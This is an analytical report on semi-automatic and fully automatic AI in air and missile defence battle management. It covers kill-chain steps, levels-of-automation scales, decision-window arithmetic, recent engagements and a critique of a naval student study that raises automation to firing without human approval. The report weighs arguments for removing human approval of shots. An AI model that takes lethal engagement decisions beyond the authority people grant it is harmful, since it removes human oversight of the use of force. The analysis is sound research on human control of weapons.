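# Semi-automatic and fully automatic AI in air and missile defence battle management

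## How an air defence battle is run and where automation can enter

Air and missile defence means finding hostile aircraft, drones and missiles and stopping them before they reach their targets. These threats differ widely. A ballistic missile burns its engine briefly and then coasts along an arc. A cruise missile flies under power the whole way, often low, and can turn. Drones range from hobby quadcopters to aircraft the size of a fighter. The defender has radars, interceptor missiles, guns and fighter aircraft, and a network of people and computers that must coordinate them.

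Battle management means deciding which threats to engage, with which weapons, in what order and on whose authority. Commanders make some of these decisions before any attack. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the main US doctrine on the subject, they rank the bases, ports and cities that matter most, then draw up a shorter list of those they can actually defend, because there are usually too few batteries to protect them all. Once the attack starts, a crew can let a threat through (a "leaker") or shoot at a friendly aircraft, an airliner or nothing at all (a false engagement). Guarding against one of these errors tends to raise the risk of the other, and automation can change both risks.

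### One missile, step by step

Forces break an engagement into six steps, called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, bases its model of air defence on these steps. Writers on automation mostly use "kill chain" in this sense, but in its air defence field manual the U.S. Army (2020) lists much the same actions under other names and uses the term for the line of commanders who can authorise a shot.

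Suppose a cruise missile is flying towards an air base defended by a battery of surface-to-air missiles, and a radar picks up an echo. Sensor operators have already chosen where the radar looks, and they watch the display for anything new. An operator or a computer process must evaluate the echo before it becomes a track, which is the system's running record of one object's position, speed and assigned identity. Fixing the object means determining where it is, while tracking it means updating the record as new echoes arrive and merging reports from several radars so that one missile does not appear as three. Computers have done most of this work for decades.

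The identification officer now has to identify the track, using two broad kinds of evidence. Positive identification uses the object's point of origin, its appearance to a pilot, its radar characteristics, or its reply to an "identification friend or foe" signal, a coded radio question that friendly transponders answer. Procedural identification uses the object's behaviour. Planners give friendly aircraft set routes, heights and times, and the officer may assume that an aircraft keeping to them is friendly and that one breaking them is hostile. Our missile sends no reply and follows no approved route, which suggests that it is hostile, though a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder and a lost pilot would look similar on both counts. The officer labels the track friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown, and much of what follows depends on that label.

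Commanders decide how sure the officer must be of a target's identity. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe an attack by many aircraft and cruise missiles at once, perhaps with nuclear or chemical warheads. A commander may then accept weaker identification, and more risk of hitting friendly forces, to reduce the risk of an attacker getting through.

In the target step, the crew works out what the missile is heading for and where and when it will hit, then pairs the missile with a unit, a launcher and an interceptor. Someone with commit authority can order the battery to prepare, for instance by putting its fire-control radar on the track. Ordering or permitting a shot requires a separate engagement authority, and the officer who holds it may sit in the battery or several levels above it.

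Once the officer approves an engagement, the launcher crew have little left to do. In a battery of Patriot, the US Army's long-range surface-to-air missile system, they have already emplaced and loaded the launcher, and operators in a control van send the command to fire by data link. Those operators follow a method of fire. In shoot-look-shoot, they fire once, check the result and fire again if necessary. In a salvo, they fire two interceptors almost together because there is no time to check the result between shots. In a ripple, they space the shots at fixed intervals. Under a saturation attack, which brings more threats at once than the defence can handle one by one, a gunner with fire-and-forget missiles may shoot at one target and turn to the next without waiting to see the result.

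Last comes assessment. Radar data show whether the interceptor destroyed the missile, and if it missed, the sequence starts again with less time left.

### Permission to fire

Three sets of orders govern the moment of firing, and any automated system has to work inside them.

Rules of engagement are standing orders that set out when a force may use its weapons. Senior commanders issue them after legal advice, and subordinate commanders can tighten but not loosen them. A rule might forbid firing at aircraft beyond visual range, for example, or firing across a border. None of these rules removes the right of self-defence, which U.S. Air Force doctrine treats as inherent in every set of rules and every weapons control procedure, although whether it extends to defending others depends on the instructions for the operation.

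Weapons control status is much coarser, a single word that a commander can broadcast and change within seconds. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. With the same radar data, a crew may therefore fire at a track that is still "unknown" under weapons free but not under weapons tight.

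In US doctrine, engagement authority starts with the joint force commander, who normally delegates it to an area air defence commander, who may delegate it further. It can be held at different levels for different threats. In an example from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, short-range crews decide whether to engage cruise missiles and drones, missile batteries decide on ballistic missiles, and sector headquarters or higher decide on enemy aircraft. This division makes sense because a ballistic missile leaves little time and can soon be told apart from an airliner, whereas an aircraft usually leaves more time and a mistake may kill a planeload of people.

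Headquarters can also vary how much control it keeps over its batteries. Under centralised control, a battery must ask permission to engage each track. Under decentralised control, the higher headquarters monitors and intervenes only to stop a bad shot or to keep two batteries from firing at the same target. Doctrine calls this "management by exception", a term also used for the supervision of machines. In a third mode, "autonomous operations", a battery has lost all contact with its headquarters and its human commander fights on under the last orders received. This term may mislead readers who know the word "autonomous" from the debate on autonomous weapons.

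Commanders can delegate the authority to engage far down the chain of command. A U.S. Army manual gives the example of an intensifying air battle in which the leaders of two- or three-soldier Avenger missile teams receive that authority. Commanders remain answerable for what their subordinates do. The manual is about delegation to people, but a commander who delegates a decision to software would presumably be just as answerable.

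### Three vocabularies for sharing the work

Software can enter at any of these steps, and people describe how far it has entered in at least three ways.

*Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a report by another Naval Postgraduate School team, draws the plainest distinction between semi-automatic and automatic settings. In a semi-automatic setting, AI assists the crew in ways that range from only giving advice to carrying out operations under set conditions, such as when time is short. In an automatic setting, AI executes operations on its own. The report says a fully automatic setting differs entirely from current concepts of operations, the agreed descriptions of how a force will use a system and who decides what. In the report's model of an engagement, once sensing is done, the engagement either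 runs under full automation or keeps a human in the loop. The second option is slower because people have to work through their planned responses.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a finer scale of ten levels, from a human who does everything to a machine that decides and acts alone.

The third vocabulary describes the human's position relative to the loop. *Human-On-the-Loop* (Verney and Vinçotte, 2021), written by two retired French air force officers who work for Airbus, defines the terms for air command. With a human *in* the loop, software may sort the information, but the commander remains in charge of developing options, choosing one and carrying it out. With a human *on* the loop, AI develops the solutions under supervision, and the human can pick a different one or veto. With a human *out of* the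 loop, AI develops and executes solutions without human intervention.

The table sets the three side by side for the decision to fire. The match is approximate, for reasons that follow it.

| Level | Division of work | If the crew does nothing | Loop term | Setting in Cruz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human does everything | No shot | In | Neither: manual |
| 2 | Machine lists all the options | No shot | In | Semi-automatic |
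| 3 | Machine narrows them to a few | No shot | In | Semi-automatic |
| 4 | Machine recommends one | No shot | In | Semi-automatic |
| 5 | Machine acts if the human approves | No shot | In | Semi-automatic |
| 6 | Machine acts unless the human vetoes in time | Shot | On | Semi-automatic under narrow preset conditions, otherwise automatic |
| 7 | Machine acts, then informs the human | Shot | Out, for that shot | As level 6 |
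| 8 | Machine acts, informs the human if asked | Shot | Out | As level 6 |
| 9 | Machine acts, informs the human only if its program calls for it | Shot | Out | As level 6 |
| 10 | Machine decides and acts, ignoring the human | Shot | Out | Automatic |

Nobody disagrees about how to classify systems at either end of the range. A screen that recommends a target is level 4, semi-automatic, with a human in the loop. A weapon that finds, chooses and fires on targets with no way for the crew to intervene is level 10, automatic, with the human out of the loop.

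Intermediate cases are harder to classify. Cruz and colleagues open their report with a fictional example in which a junior officer is on night watch aboard a destroyer. His screen shows an inbound missile and the ship it is probably heading for, and prompts him to decide whether to engage. He doubts the warning and telephones the captain. While they are talking, the missile crosses a preset threshold and the ship's laser shoots it down. By the report's definition this looks semi-automatic, since the software acted only under a condition fixed in advance. On the ten-level scale it is about level 6. The officer was nominally "on the loop", because he could presumably have refused the engagement. But he had not noticed that the laser was charging, so he did not know his time to refuse was running out and was not supervising the system in any useful sense.

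Jones and colleagues think some tasks in the kill chain should, in most circumstances, keep a human in the decision. For a ship under fire from several missiles, though, they allow that the software might decide to engage as a last resort, after the engagement has passed certain preset gates and no operator has acted. Such a system operates at level 4 or 5 of the ten-level scale for most of the engagement and at level 6 or 7 at the end, so describing it takes two numbers. The term "semi-automatic" covers both phases because it allows for conditions.

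That flexibility is also the weakness of the term "semi-automatic". Every automatic mode has some condition attached, if only that a commander has switched it on, and the definition sets no limit on how broad the conditions may be. One person could describe "Fire by itself at anything fast that comes inside ten kilometres, during an attack" as conditional assistance, and another could call it full automation. The similar term "semi-autonomous" adds to the confusion, because Verney and Vinçotte use it for the mode in which the human is in charge of everything, which is only the most cautious form of what Cruz and colleagues call semi-automatic.

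Terms such as "human in the loop" are less precise than they sound. The aviation safety site SKYbrary treats the role of pilots and air traffic controllers as a question of which level of automation to use, rather than a yes-or-no choice about keeping a human in the loop. In air defence, the term covers both an officer who has two seconds to approve a single recommendation and one who has ten minutes to choose among five options.

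For the decision to fire, the most useful dividing line on the scale is probably between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, which engineers call management by consent, the machine proposes a shot and fires only if a person approves. At level 6, called management by exception, it fires unless someone stops it in time. This difference closely resembles the one between centralised and decentralised control of a battery, with software in place of the junior unit.

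A system can also operate at several levels of automation at once. Parasuraman and his colleagues apply their scale separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A battery might build tracks with almost no human involvement, suggest identities for an officer to confirm, and leave firing entirely manual. Jones and colleagues adopt the principle, from later work on cockpits and air traffic control, that no automated system has one overall level. A description such as "a level 6 air defence system" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the function.

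The scale describes systems well, but it is less clear that it can predict how crews will behave when using them. Jamieson and Skraaning, who also study how people work with automation, agree with another researcher that models of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that their predictions can differ from what happens in practice. Someone who knows that a battery fires at level 6 knows what the crew is allowed to do, but little about whether they will manage to do it.

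### Written rules and learned behaviour

All three vocabularies describe who acts but not how the software reaches its answer, which it can do in two very different ways.

In the older approach, engineers write rules. For example, the computer marks a track as a threat if it is above a set speed, below a set height, heading for the defended area and not responding to identification requests. Air defence has relied on software like this for decades, and Patriot had an automatic engagement mode in the 1980s. The rules can get very long, but someone can read them, trace which condition produced a given result and change that condition.

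In machine learning, engineers supply examples and a training procedure, and the procedure produces the decision rule. Jones and colleagues describe this as essentially the automation of algorithm development. In supervised learning, the most common form, the examples are labelled, such as a thousand radar tracks marked as cruise missiles and a thousand marked as airliners. The procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs match the labels. In unsupervised learning, the program groups unlabelled data by the patterns it finds. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions and adjusts according to the results. All of these methods often produce a mass of numerical weights, and Jones and colleagues note that the final product often lacks the details behind its determinations.

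Sources differ on what counts as AI. Cruz and colleagues use "automation" for programmed rules and "AI" only for systems that learn from patterns and apply what they learn to new data. Verney and Vinçotte write of "rule-based AI", which would be a contradiction under that definition. Readers therefore cannot tell what kind of software a battery has from the statement that it "uses AI" alone.

Automation that follows written rules is easier to predict than a system that learns from data. Written rules let a commander know before the battle, at least in principle, what will trigger a shot. For a learned system, the commander has to rely on test results, which are evidence only about cases that resemble the tests, and an enemy has every reason to attack in a way that doesn't resemble them. In one scenario from Cruz and colleagues, a ship's software has seen only harmless drone swarms, so it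 fails to flag a smaller swarm that attacks.

They also describe AI systems as non-deterministic and evolving. This is true of a system that keeps learning in service, because the software in use may differ from the version that passed its tests. Engineers can prevent this by freezing the weights after training. A frozen network will normally give the same output every time for the same input, but nobody can predict by reading it what it will do with an input it has never had.

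A written rule can be clear, work exactly as its author intended and still misidentify an aircraft. Patriot and Aegis, the combat system on many US warships, could both identify tracks automatically using such rules long before modern machine learning. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that automatic identification is faster in a saturated battle, but warn that it can also lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians and accidental protection for the enemy. For some tasks, nobody knows how to write good rules. Telling a small hostile drone from a small friendly one is a plausible example. A learned classifier may well make fewer mistakes at this task, although its mistakes are harder to foresee.

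Verney and Vinçotte would take the human out of the loop only in exceptional, defined situations. Missile defence is one of their examples, because its tempo can be too fast for sound human judgement. Even then, they would permit only rule-based software, for a limited time, after vetted design and heavy testing in simulation. They consider learning systems used in real time probably undesirable in command, because the solutions these systems propose are unpredictable, but they do not rule out systems that have passed the same kind of validation. Their argument rests on professional judgement, not experiment, and they say it is too early to fix the limits. The restriction is still sensible, because it applies to the step where a mistake is hardest to undo.

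It is also harder to apply than it sounds. The firing rule may be simple enough for any officer to read, such as "engage if the track is hostile and inside this zone". But if a learned classifier earlier in the kill chain decides which tracks are hostile, the firing decision is only as predictable as that classifier.

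## How much time there is to decide

The decision window is the time between detecting a threat and the last moment at which launching an interceptor is still useful. The equipment uses up part of that time. People have the rest for identifying the track, reaching whoever holds engagement authority and approving a shot. For a threat flying straight at the defender at a constant speed, the crew's share is:

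W = (detection range − minimum intercept range) / threat speed − interceptor flight time − system reaction time

Detection range is the distance at which the radar first picks up the threat. Minimum intercept range is the shortest distance at which a hit can still protect the ship. At closer range, the interceptor has no room to steer, or the wreckage hits the ship anyway. Dividing the difference between the two ranges by the threat's speed gives the time the threat takes to travel from one to the other. The interceptor's flight time is then subtracted, because the interceptor must launch early enough to meet the threat at the minimum range. System reaction time is the time the equipment takes for its own tasks, such as confirming that the echo is real, calculating an intercept and igniting the motor.

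Jones and colleagues built their model of the kill chain on the same principle. They took the time that the incoming threat allowed and divided it among the steps, so a faster threat left less time for each.

### A missile coming over the horizon

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth is curved, so a missile skimming the sea stays hidden below the horizon until it is quite close, however powerful the radar is. A standard approximation, which allows for the slight bending of the waves in the atmosphere, gives the horizon distance in kilometres as 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, that is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 km.

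Suppose the ship has to hit the missile at least 2 km away, with an interceptor that averages 900 metres per second. The missile must cover 25.6 km to reach that limit, and the interceptor needs 2.2 seconds to get there. A subsonic missile at 290 metres per second takes 88.4 seconds, which leaves a window of about 86 seconds before subtracting system delays. A supersonic missile at 850 metres per second takes 30.2 seconds, which leaves 28 seconds.

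Both figures are optimistic because they assume that the radar detects the missile against the waves as soon as it clears the horizon, and that the crew fires only once, at the last moment. A crew that wants to shoot, look and shoot again has to start earlier. If it needs five seconds to judge whether the first interceptor hit, the time for deciding on that first shot falls from 86 seconds to 77 against the subsonic missile, and from 28 to 14 against the supersonic one. The time falls more in the supersonic case because the first interceptor has to meet the missile about 8 km out, and the missile keeps closing at 850 metres per second during the interceptor's longer flight.

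### More missiles than approvals

Even 28 seconds may be enough to stop one missile, but attackers rarely send only one. Suppose that several clear the horizon together, that the system takes 8 seconds to react, and that an operator then needs 10 seconds to look at each track and approve a shot. Of the 86 seconds available against subsonic missiles, 78 remain after the system reacts, which is enough for seven approvals. Against supersonic missiles, 20 of the 28 seconds remain, which is enough for two. Any further missiles would not be fired at, however good the interceptors are.

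The table shows what happens to those numbers when one thing changes at a time.

| Arrangement | Shots approved in time, subsonic | Shots approved in time, supersonic |
|---|---|---|
| One operator, radar at 20 m | 7 | 2 |
| Two operators | 14 | 4 |
| One operator, radar at 40 m | 10 | 2 |
| One operator, radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m | 79 | 26 |
| One operator who leaves time for a second shot | 6 | 0 |
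| One approval for the whole raid | Limited by launchers | Limited by launchers |

Adding operators multiplies the total number of approvals, provided that each operator has engagement authority and they divide the sky so that no two approve the same target. It does not make any single approval faster, because the operators work in parallel. Against the supersonic missile, with a second shot in reserve, the first approval has to come within about six seconds, so ten operators who each need ten seconds would all be too late.

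Earlier detection gives everyone more time, but a taller mast adds little. Doubling the radar's height adds nine seconds against the supersonic missile, not quite enough for a third approval. An aircraft's radar at 3,000 metres could detect the same missile about 235 km away. That gain depends on whether the radar can pick out such a small target at that distance and whether the ship can fire using the aircraft's data.

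If a commander approves every engagement in a raid at once, human approval is no longer the bottleneck. Layton proposes a version of this for air defence in *AI-Enabled War-in-the-Air*. Software would give the commander a prioritised list of approaching targets, with a weapon and a time for each. After approval, more software would assign the weapons and pass on the targeting data. Layton counts this as human control in or on the loop, but it gives the commander less control than approving each shot. With twenty tracks and ten seconds to decide, the commander has half a second per track, which is only enough to judge whether the list as a whole looks like an attack. An airliner wrongly listed as a target would probably be approved with the rest. If the approval also covers missiles that appear later, the commander has approved a rule for choosing targets as well as the targets on the list.

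The number of missiles an operator can handle also depends on their spacing. If the subsonic missiles arrive five seconds apart instead of together, the same operator can deal with fourteen before missing one, because the early approvals happen while later missiles are still below the horizon. Daily totals are therefore a poor guide to saturation, which depends on how many threats arrive within one battery's window. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates detected 137 ballistic missiles and 209 drones on 28 February, the first day of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. At ten seconds each, approving engagements against all 346 would take less than an hour of operator time, spread over a day and several batteries.

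The ten-second figure is an assumption, and much depends on it. Jones and colleagues say their project left work for others, including timing human decisions and simulating several engagements at once.

### Other threats, other windows

Close-in ship defence allows the least time to decide. In January 2024 a cruise missile fired by Yemen's Iran-backed Houthi movement came within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's close-in gun system destroyed it. SOFX's *US Navy Destroyer Deploys CIWS to Neutralize Incoming Houthi Missile*, citing officials who spoke to CNN, reports that US destroyers had intercepted earlier missiles at eight miles or more. A missile travelling at 290 metres per second is 44 seconds away at eight miles but less than six at one mile, which is too little time for a ten-second approval. The Navy's Phalanx close-in gun can therefore detect and shoot at incoming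 objects without human permission, according to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* (2025). A person makes the decision earlier, by switching the gun to that mode.

A propeller drone such as the Iranian Shahed-136 is at the other extreme, flying at roughly 50 metres per second. If the ship's radar saw it at 27.6 km, the operator from the example would have time for fifty approvals. But such drones are hard to detect. David Shank, a retired US Army colonel who commanded a Patriot battalion, says in TWZ's *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran’s Barrages* that a radar crew not looking for a target of that size and speed will not see it. If the radar picks up the drones only at 5 km, the operator has time for four approvals. A swarm is dangerous mainly because it is detected late and contains many drones.

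Attackers can also combine attack drones with advanced ballistic missiles in the same strikes, as Iran was doing by July 2026 (Turse, 2026, *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses*). A crew that handles tracks in the order they appear may spend its time on drones that are still minutes away while the much shorter time to engage a ballistic missile runs out. Sorting the tracks by deadline would fix this, and software can do that without any authority to fire.

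A hypersonic glider leaves its rocket high in the atmosphere and then flies at more than five times the speed of sound, well below the arc of a ballistic missile. At an altitude of 40 km, it would rise above a surface radar's horizon roughly 800 km away. At 2 km per second, it would then take nearly seven minutes to arrive, several times longer than the sea-skimmer. But because it can turn, the crew may not know until late in the flight which city or base it is heading for, and so which battery should fire. The useful part of that time starts only once they know.

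An intercontinental ballistic missile flies for about half an hour, and satellites can detect the heat of its launch. If the defenders have a firm track after five minutes, must intercept at least five minutes before impact, and use an interceptor that flies for ten, people have ten minutes to decide about a single missile. The interceptor's flight takes up a third of the total time, compared with only two seconds for the ship.

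Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, argues that the timelines of hypersonic salvos and massed attacks require Golden Dome, the planned US shield against missile attack, to have command and control that makes decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). The flight time of one missile would not support that conclusion. A large salvo might, if hundreds of missiles and decoys have to be matched to interceptors at many sites and each launch affects which interceptors are left for the other targets. Even so, this supports having a machine draw up the plan, which a person with ten minutes could still approve.

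### What crews have reported

The destroyer USS Carney engaged Houthi weapons in the Red Sea 51 times between October 2023 and the spring of 2024. The fastest engagements were against anti-ship ballistic missiles. *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) recounts how the ship's captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, described them to reporters. The crew had to establish whether the missile was coming towards them and whether they could reach it, then make sure that nobody was out on deck. All this took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds". The 8 and 10 seconds in the example above add up to 18, near the top of Robertson's range.

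Robertson credited the crew's ability to keep up to training and trust in his watch teams, and said that they carried out "pre-planned responses", according to Military Times' *Inside the USS Carney’s harrowing and unprecedented deployment* (2024). The crew had therefore decided much of what to do before the missile appeared. Robertson declined to discuss the ship's weapon systems in detail, and his nine-second figure does not separate the time used by people from the time used by computers. It shows that a crewed ship can fight at this speed, but not that a person considered each shot.

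Patriot crews had longer at Al Udeid, the US air base in Qatar that Iran attacked in June 2025. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the lieutenant directing the fire, aged 25 or 26, knew there would be about 120 seconds "to either succeed or fail". President Trump said Iran had warned that it would fire 14 missiles. After 8 seconds of system delay, one officer taking ten seconds to approve fire on each missile would get through eleven in 120 seconds, and fewer once the interceptors' flight time is subtracted. Two US batteries and Qatari crews defended the base, which would have been enough if they divided the missiles properly among themselves. US officials reported no casualties.

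The two minutes followed a day of preparation. *Largest Patriot Missile Salvo In U.S. Military History* (Altman, 2025) reports that US commanders had warning that morning, and that most people had already left the base. By sunset, headquarters had told the crews to point their launchers north, and the soldiers outside had turned a key that gave the lieutenant control of the missiles. After that, identifying a ballistic missile from the north can't have taken much thought. Deciding in the same two minutes would have been much harder with airliners overhead and no warning.

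*'Red Status. Possible incoming'* (Harding, 2026) gives an air defence officer's account of the frantic opening of Iran's attacks in the 2026 war, under a headline about Kuwait's "longest five minutes". The five minutes probably cover a whole wave of missiles rather than one shot. In *One minute to impact* (Harding, 2026), the analyst Francis Tusa thinks crews in Kuwait may have as little as 45 seconds to respond to some attacks.

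Kuwait City is less than 90 km from Iran. A missile covering 90 km in 45 seconds would be travelling at 2 km per second, so Tusa's estimate is plausible for a ballistic missile. A Shahed drone would take half an hour to fly the same distance, so the short distance does not explain why one hit the terminal at Kuwait's airport in early June 2026. That attack involved 30 drones and missiles, killed one person and injured 63. Jeremy Binnie of the defence intelligence company Janes attributed the hit to gaps in the short-range defences against drones and to the size of the attack, since the more weapons an attacker uses, the more likely it is that some get through.

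### The argument for not waiting

Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, then head of the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, argued for more autonomy at a symposium in Huntsville, Alabama, in August 2025. He said drone swarms would soon be large enough to overwhelm existing defences, and he wanted a system that could tell threats apart, positively identify them and automatically select the right interceptor or jammer. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said.

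He is partly right about saturation. A person needs the same time to look at each track, however many drones the enemy builds. If people must approve shots one by one, the defence can therefore engage more targets only by adding trained people with authority to fire, while the attacker can add cheap aircraft.

But Gainey's remarks are more careful than the headline above them. The phrase "Act first, ask later" is Defense One's, and so is the statement that future defences must be trustworthy enough to destroy targets without involving a human. The words quoted from Gainey are about identifying threats and selecting weapons. A system can do both and still wait for a person to approve the shot, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale. If good identification and a ready-made weapon choice cut each approval from ten seconds to five, the operator facing subsonic missiles could approve fifteen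 shots instead of seven. Gainey also said that more sensors, more intelligence and more people mattered more than relying on autonomy alone.

Faster approval does not help a defence that is short of interceptors. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Air Defense Focus Shifts* quotes a late July 2026 estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that the stock of Patriot interceptors had fallen from 2,330 before the war to between 759 and 827. Shank estimated that the crews at Al Udeid fired two to four interceptors at each missile. At that rate, 800 interceptors are enough for 200 to 400 missiles, and the Emirates alone faced 137 in a day. Software that fires sooner will use up interceptors faster unless it is also more selective about its targets than people are.

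### Buying time by other means

Defenders can improve every term in the formula and reduce the number of missiles they face. Layton suggests extending detection range by spreading large numbers of cheap sensors across the areas an attacker must cross, most of them detecting noise, heat or radio emissions without transmitting. Since an aircraft can hide its emissions from a sensor in front of it more easily than from those beside or behind it, a deep field of sensors has several chances to detect it. The proposal is an untested concept, and it needs AI to combine the data, though not to fire. Existing radars can also share more data. Shank explains that one Patriot battery can sometimes sense for another whose radar is broken or destroyed, if they are close enough and on the same network.

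Sensors are also targets. Iran reportedly hit 12 US and allied radars and satellite terminals in the first four weeks of the 2026 war. When an attacker destroys a long-range radar, the crew has less time to decide how to respond to every later missile. A plan that relies on early detection to keep humans in charge of firing must therefore specify what the crew should do when early detection fails.

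Defenders can instead reduce the number of decisions they have to make. Shank says that US crews do not defend "dirt", so they let a ballistic missile land if it is heading for empty desert. Each missile that the computer can safely predict will miss is one fewer for the crew to deal with. Forces can also attack the launchers, and the Army's current missile defence commander, Lieutenant General John Rafferty, wants defensive units connected directly to the long-range weapons that could hit them. Decoys help by drawing missiles away from real targets, provided that the crew knows which of its positions are fake and does not use interceptors to defend them.

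Dispersal and hardened shelters reduce the harm when a crew decides too late, though they don't give it more time to decide. Army units are working with the manufacturer Raytheon on cables up to three times longer, which would spread out a Patriot battery's fire-control equipment so that one hit does not destroy all of it. Tusa asks why Kuwait has only sunshades over aircraft that could be under hardened shelters. At Al Udeid, commanders had flown out most of the aircraft days before the attack. A weapon that gets through to a nearly empty base does less harm, so a crew there can hold fire on a doubtful track for a few more seconds. None of this can be done for an airport terminal full of passengers, or for a ship, which cannot disperse itself.

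The remaining option is advance authorisation, which saves the most time and costs the least. A commander who sets the weapons control status before the attack, or delegates engagement authority to the battery, removes a telephone call that could easily use up a 28-second window. The crew still has to look at each track, which takes ten seconds per approval. To remove that delay too, the commander has to authorise the software in advance, for example to fire at anything fast, low and inbound from a given direction until midnight. This is no longer an alternative to automation, because the system is then operating at level 6 or above.

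Permission to fire may be worded identically for a person and for software, but it fails in different ways. A lieutenant authorised to fire at anything from the north can still notice that a track is climbing like an airliner and hold fire, whereas software will hold fire only if its rules or training covered that case. The lieutenant's advantage disappears in the last mile of a cruise missile's flight, when there is no time to notice anything. It may be worth keeping against drones detected thirty kilometres out, and better radar coverage would probably do more to preserve it than a faster firing mode.

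## Choosing a level of automation for each step

Once planners know roughly how long a crew will have, they can choose which decisions to leave to people and which to hand to software. It is better to set each step separately on the ten-level scale, because a single setting for the whole battery either slows down harmless tasks or takes people out of dangerous ones. Jones and colleagues applied this procedure to air and missile defence, starting with a list of decisions and ending with simulated engagements. Their method is useful, but most of their headline numbers follow from their starting assumptions.

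### Rating seventeen decisions

The team took the flow charts in US joint targeting doctrine and reduced them to 17 decisions:

- **Find:** collect data, make an initial detection, identify an emerging target.
- **Fix:** request more information, classify the target, locate it, validate the detection.
- **Track:** update the track, validate the target, check for nearby friendly forces.
- **Target:** nominate ways to engage, prioritise targets, choose the attack.
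- **Engage:** issue orders, attack the target.
- **Assess:** judge whether the shot worked, authorise another attack.

Each decision received two scores from 1 to 5, one for how likely automation was to go wrong and one for how bad the result would be. A NASA risk grid converts each pair into a single value of up to 25. Users have to look this value up because it isn't the product of the two scores (a 4 and a 4 give 22). A decision with a value below 6 gets automation level 10, from 6 to 11 level 7, from 12 to 19 level 5, and anything higher level 3.

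| Decision | Likelihood | Consequence | Risk value | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Nominate ways to engage | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Issue orders | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Judge whether the shot worked | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Classify the target | 1 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Prioritise targets | 2 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Attack the target | 3 | 3 | 15 | 5 |
| Authorise another attack | 3 | 4 | 19 | 5 |
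| Check for nearby friendly forces | 3 | 5 | 21 | 3 |
| Choose the attack | 4 | 4 | 22 | 3 |

Of the 17 decisions, seven came out at level 10, five at level 7, three at level 5 and two at level 3. Software would therefore handle the twelve decisions at levels 7 and 10 without waiting for a person, but would wait for one on the other five.

Attacking the target gets more automation than choosing the attack, which may seem odd. The team rates firing as medium risk but doesn't explain why it is safer than choosing the attack. Several of the other ratings depend on other steps in the chain. The team rates a false detection as low in consequence because later steps should catch it, and issuing orders as low risk because the operator has already chosen the attack.

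The ratings are the team's own judgement, and small changes in them can change the recommended level. The team rated the likelihood of misclassifying a target at 1, the lowest possible value, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that automatic identification can lead to friendly fire. If the likelihood were 3, the grid value would be 19 and the level would drop from 7 to 5, so a person would have to confirm every classification. For issuing orders, the table gives level 10, but the written explanation beside it gives level 7. The team advises future users to supply their own ratings, which seems right.

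Parasuraman and colleagues, who devised the ten levels, treat the effect on human performance as the main test of whether to automate a function, and reliability and the consequences of errors as secondary. Jones and colleagues cite that framework, but justify their 17 ratings almost entirely by errors and their consequences. If software does nearly all the work before an operator must choose the attack, the operator may have little idea why the target was given its label, and the risk grid has no place to record that problem.

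### Running the levels against the clock

The team then tested the levels in three scenarios, each with one incoming threat. In the longest, an early-warning radar detects a Chinese WZ-8 drone 4,828 km away, leaving the defenders 58.65 minutes. In the second, the defenders have 9.72 minutes against a DF-21D, a Chinese ballistic missile. In the shortest, a warship's radar detects a DF-17, which carries a hypersonic glider, 310 km away, leaving 1.51 minutes. The team ran each simulation 1,000 times, varying the durations by up to 10% either way.

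| Time available | Levels used | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 58.65 minutes | Level 1 for every decision | 100% |
| 9.72 minutes | Levels from the risk ratings | 0% |
| 9.72 minutes | Six decisions automated further | 100% |
| 1.51 minutes | Level 10 for every decision | 83.5% |

With the risk-based levels, the missile landed in every run while the defenders were still choosing the attack. The team then raised six steps from levels 3–7 to levels 6–10: checking for nearby friendly forces, prioritising targets, choosing the attack, attacking the target, judging whether the shot worked and authorising another attack. The whole sequence then took 8.08 minutes on average, with more than a minute and a half to spare.

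Raising the automation level of only six of the 17 decisions put all 17 at level 6 or above on the ten-level scale, so none needed a person's approval to go ahead. Jones and colleagues still call this scenario "assisted" decision making, although firing and the check that protects friendly forces had both moved from management by consent to management by exception.

The change also weakens the basis for some of the other eleven ratings. Issuing orders was low risk only because a person had chosen the attack, and in the revised version software chooses it. The team left the other ratings unchanged. Anyone who uses this method should rate the whole chain again whenever a level changes, because the safety of each step depends on the checks that remain after it.

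### How much of the result was built in

The team assumed that a person takes about 3.45 minutes per decision, which they got by dividing 58.65 minutes by 17, not by timing anyone. For fully automatic software, they divided 1.51 minutes by 17 to get about 5.3 seconds. They estimated times for the levels in between by drawing a curve between these two figures. People succeeded in the 59-minute scenario because the team had set their total decision time at 58.65 minutes.

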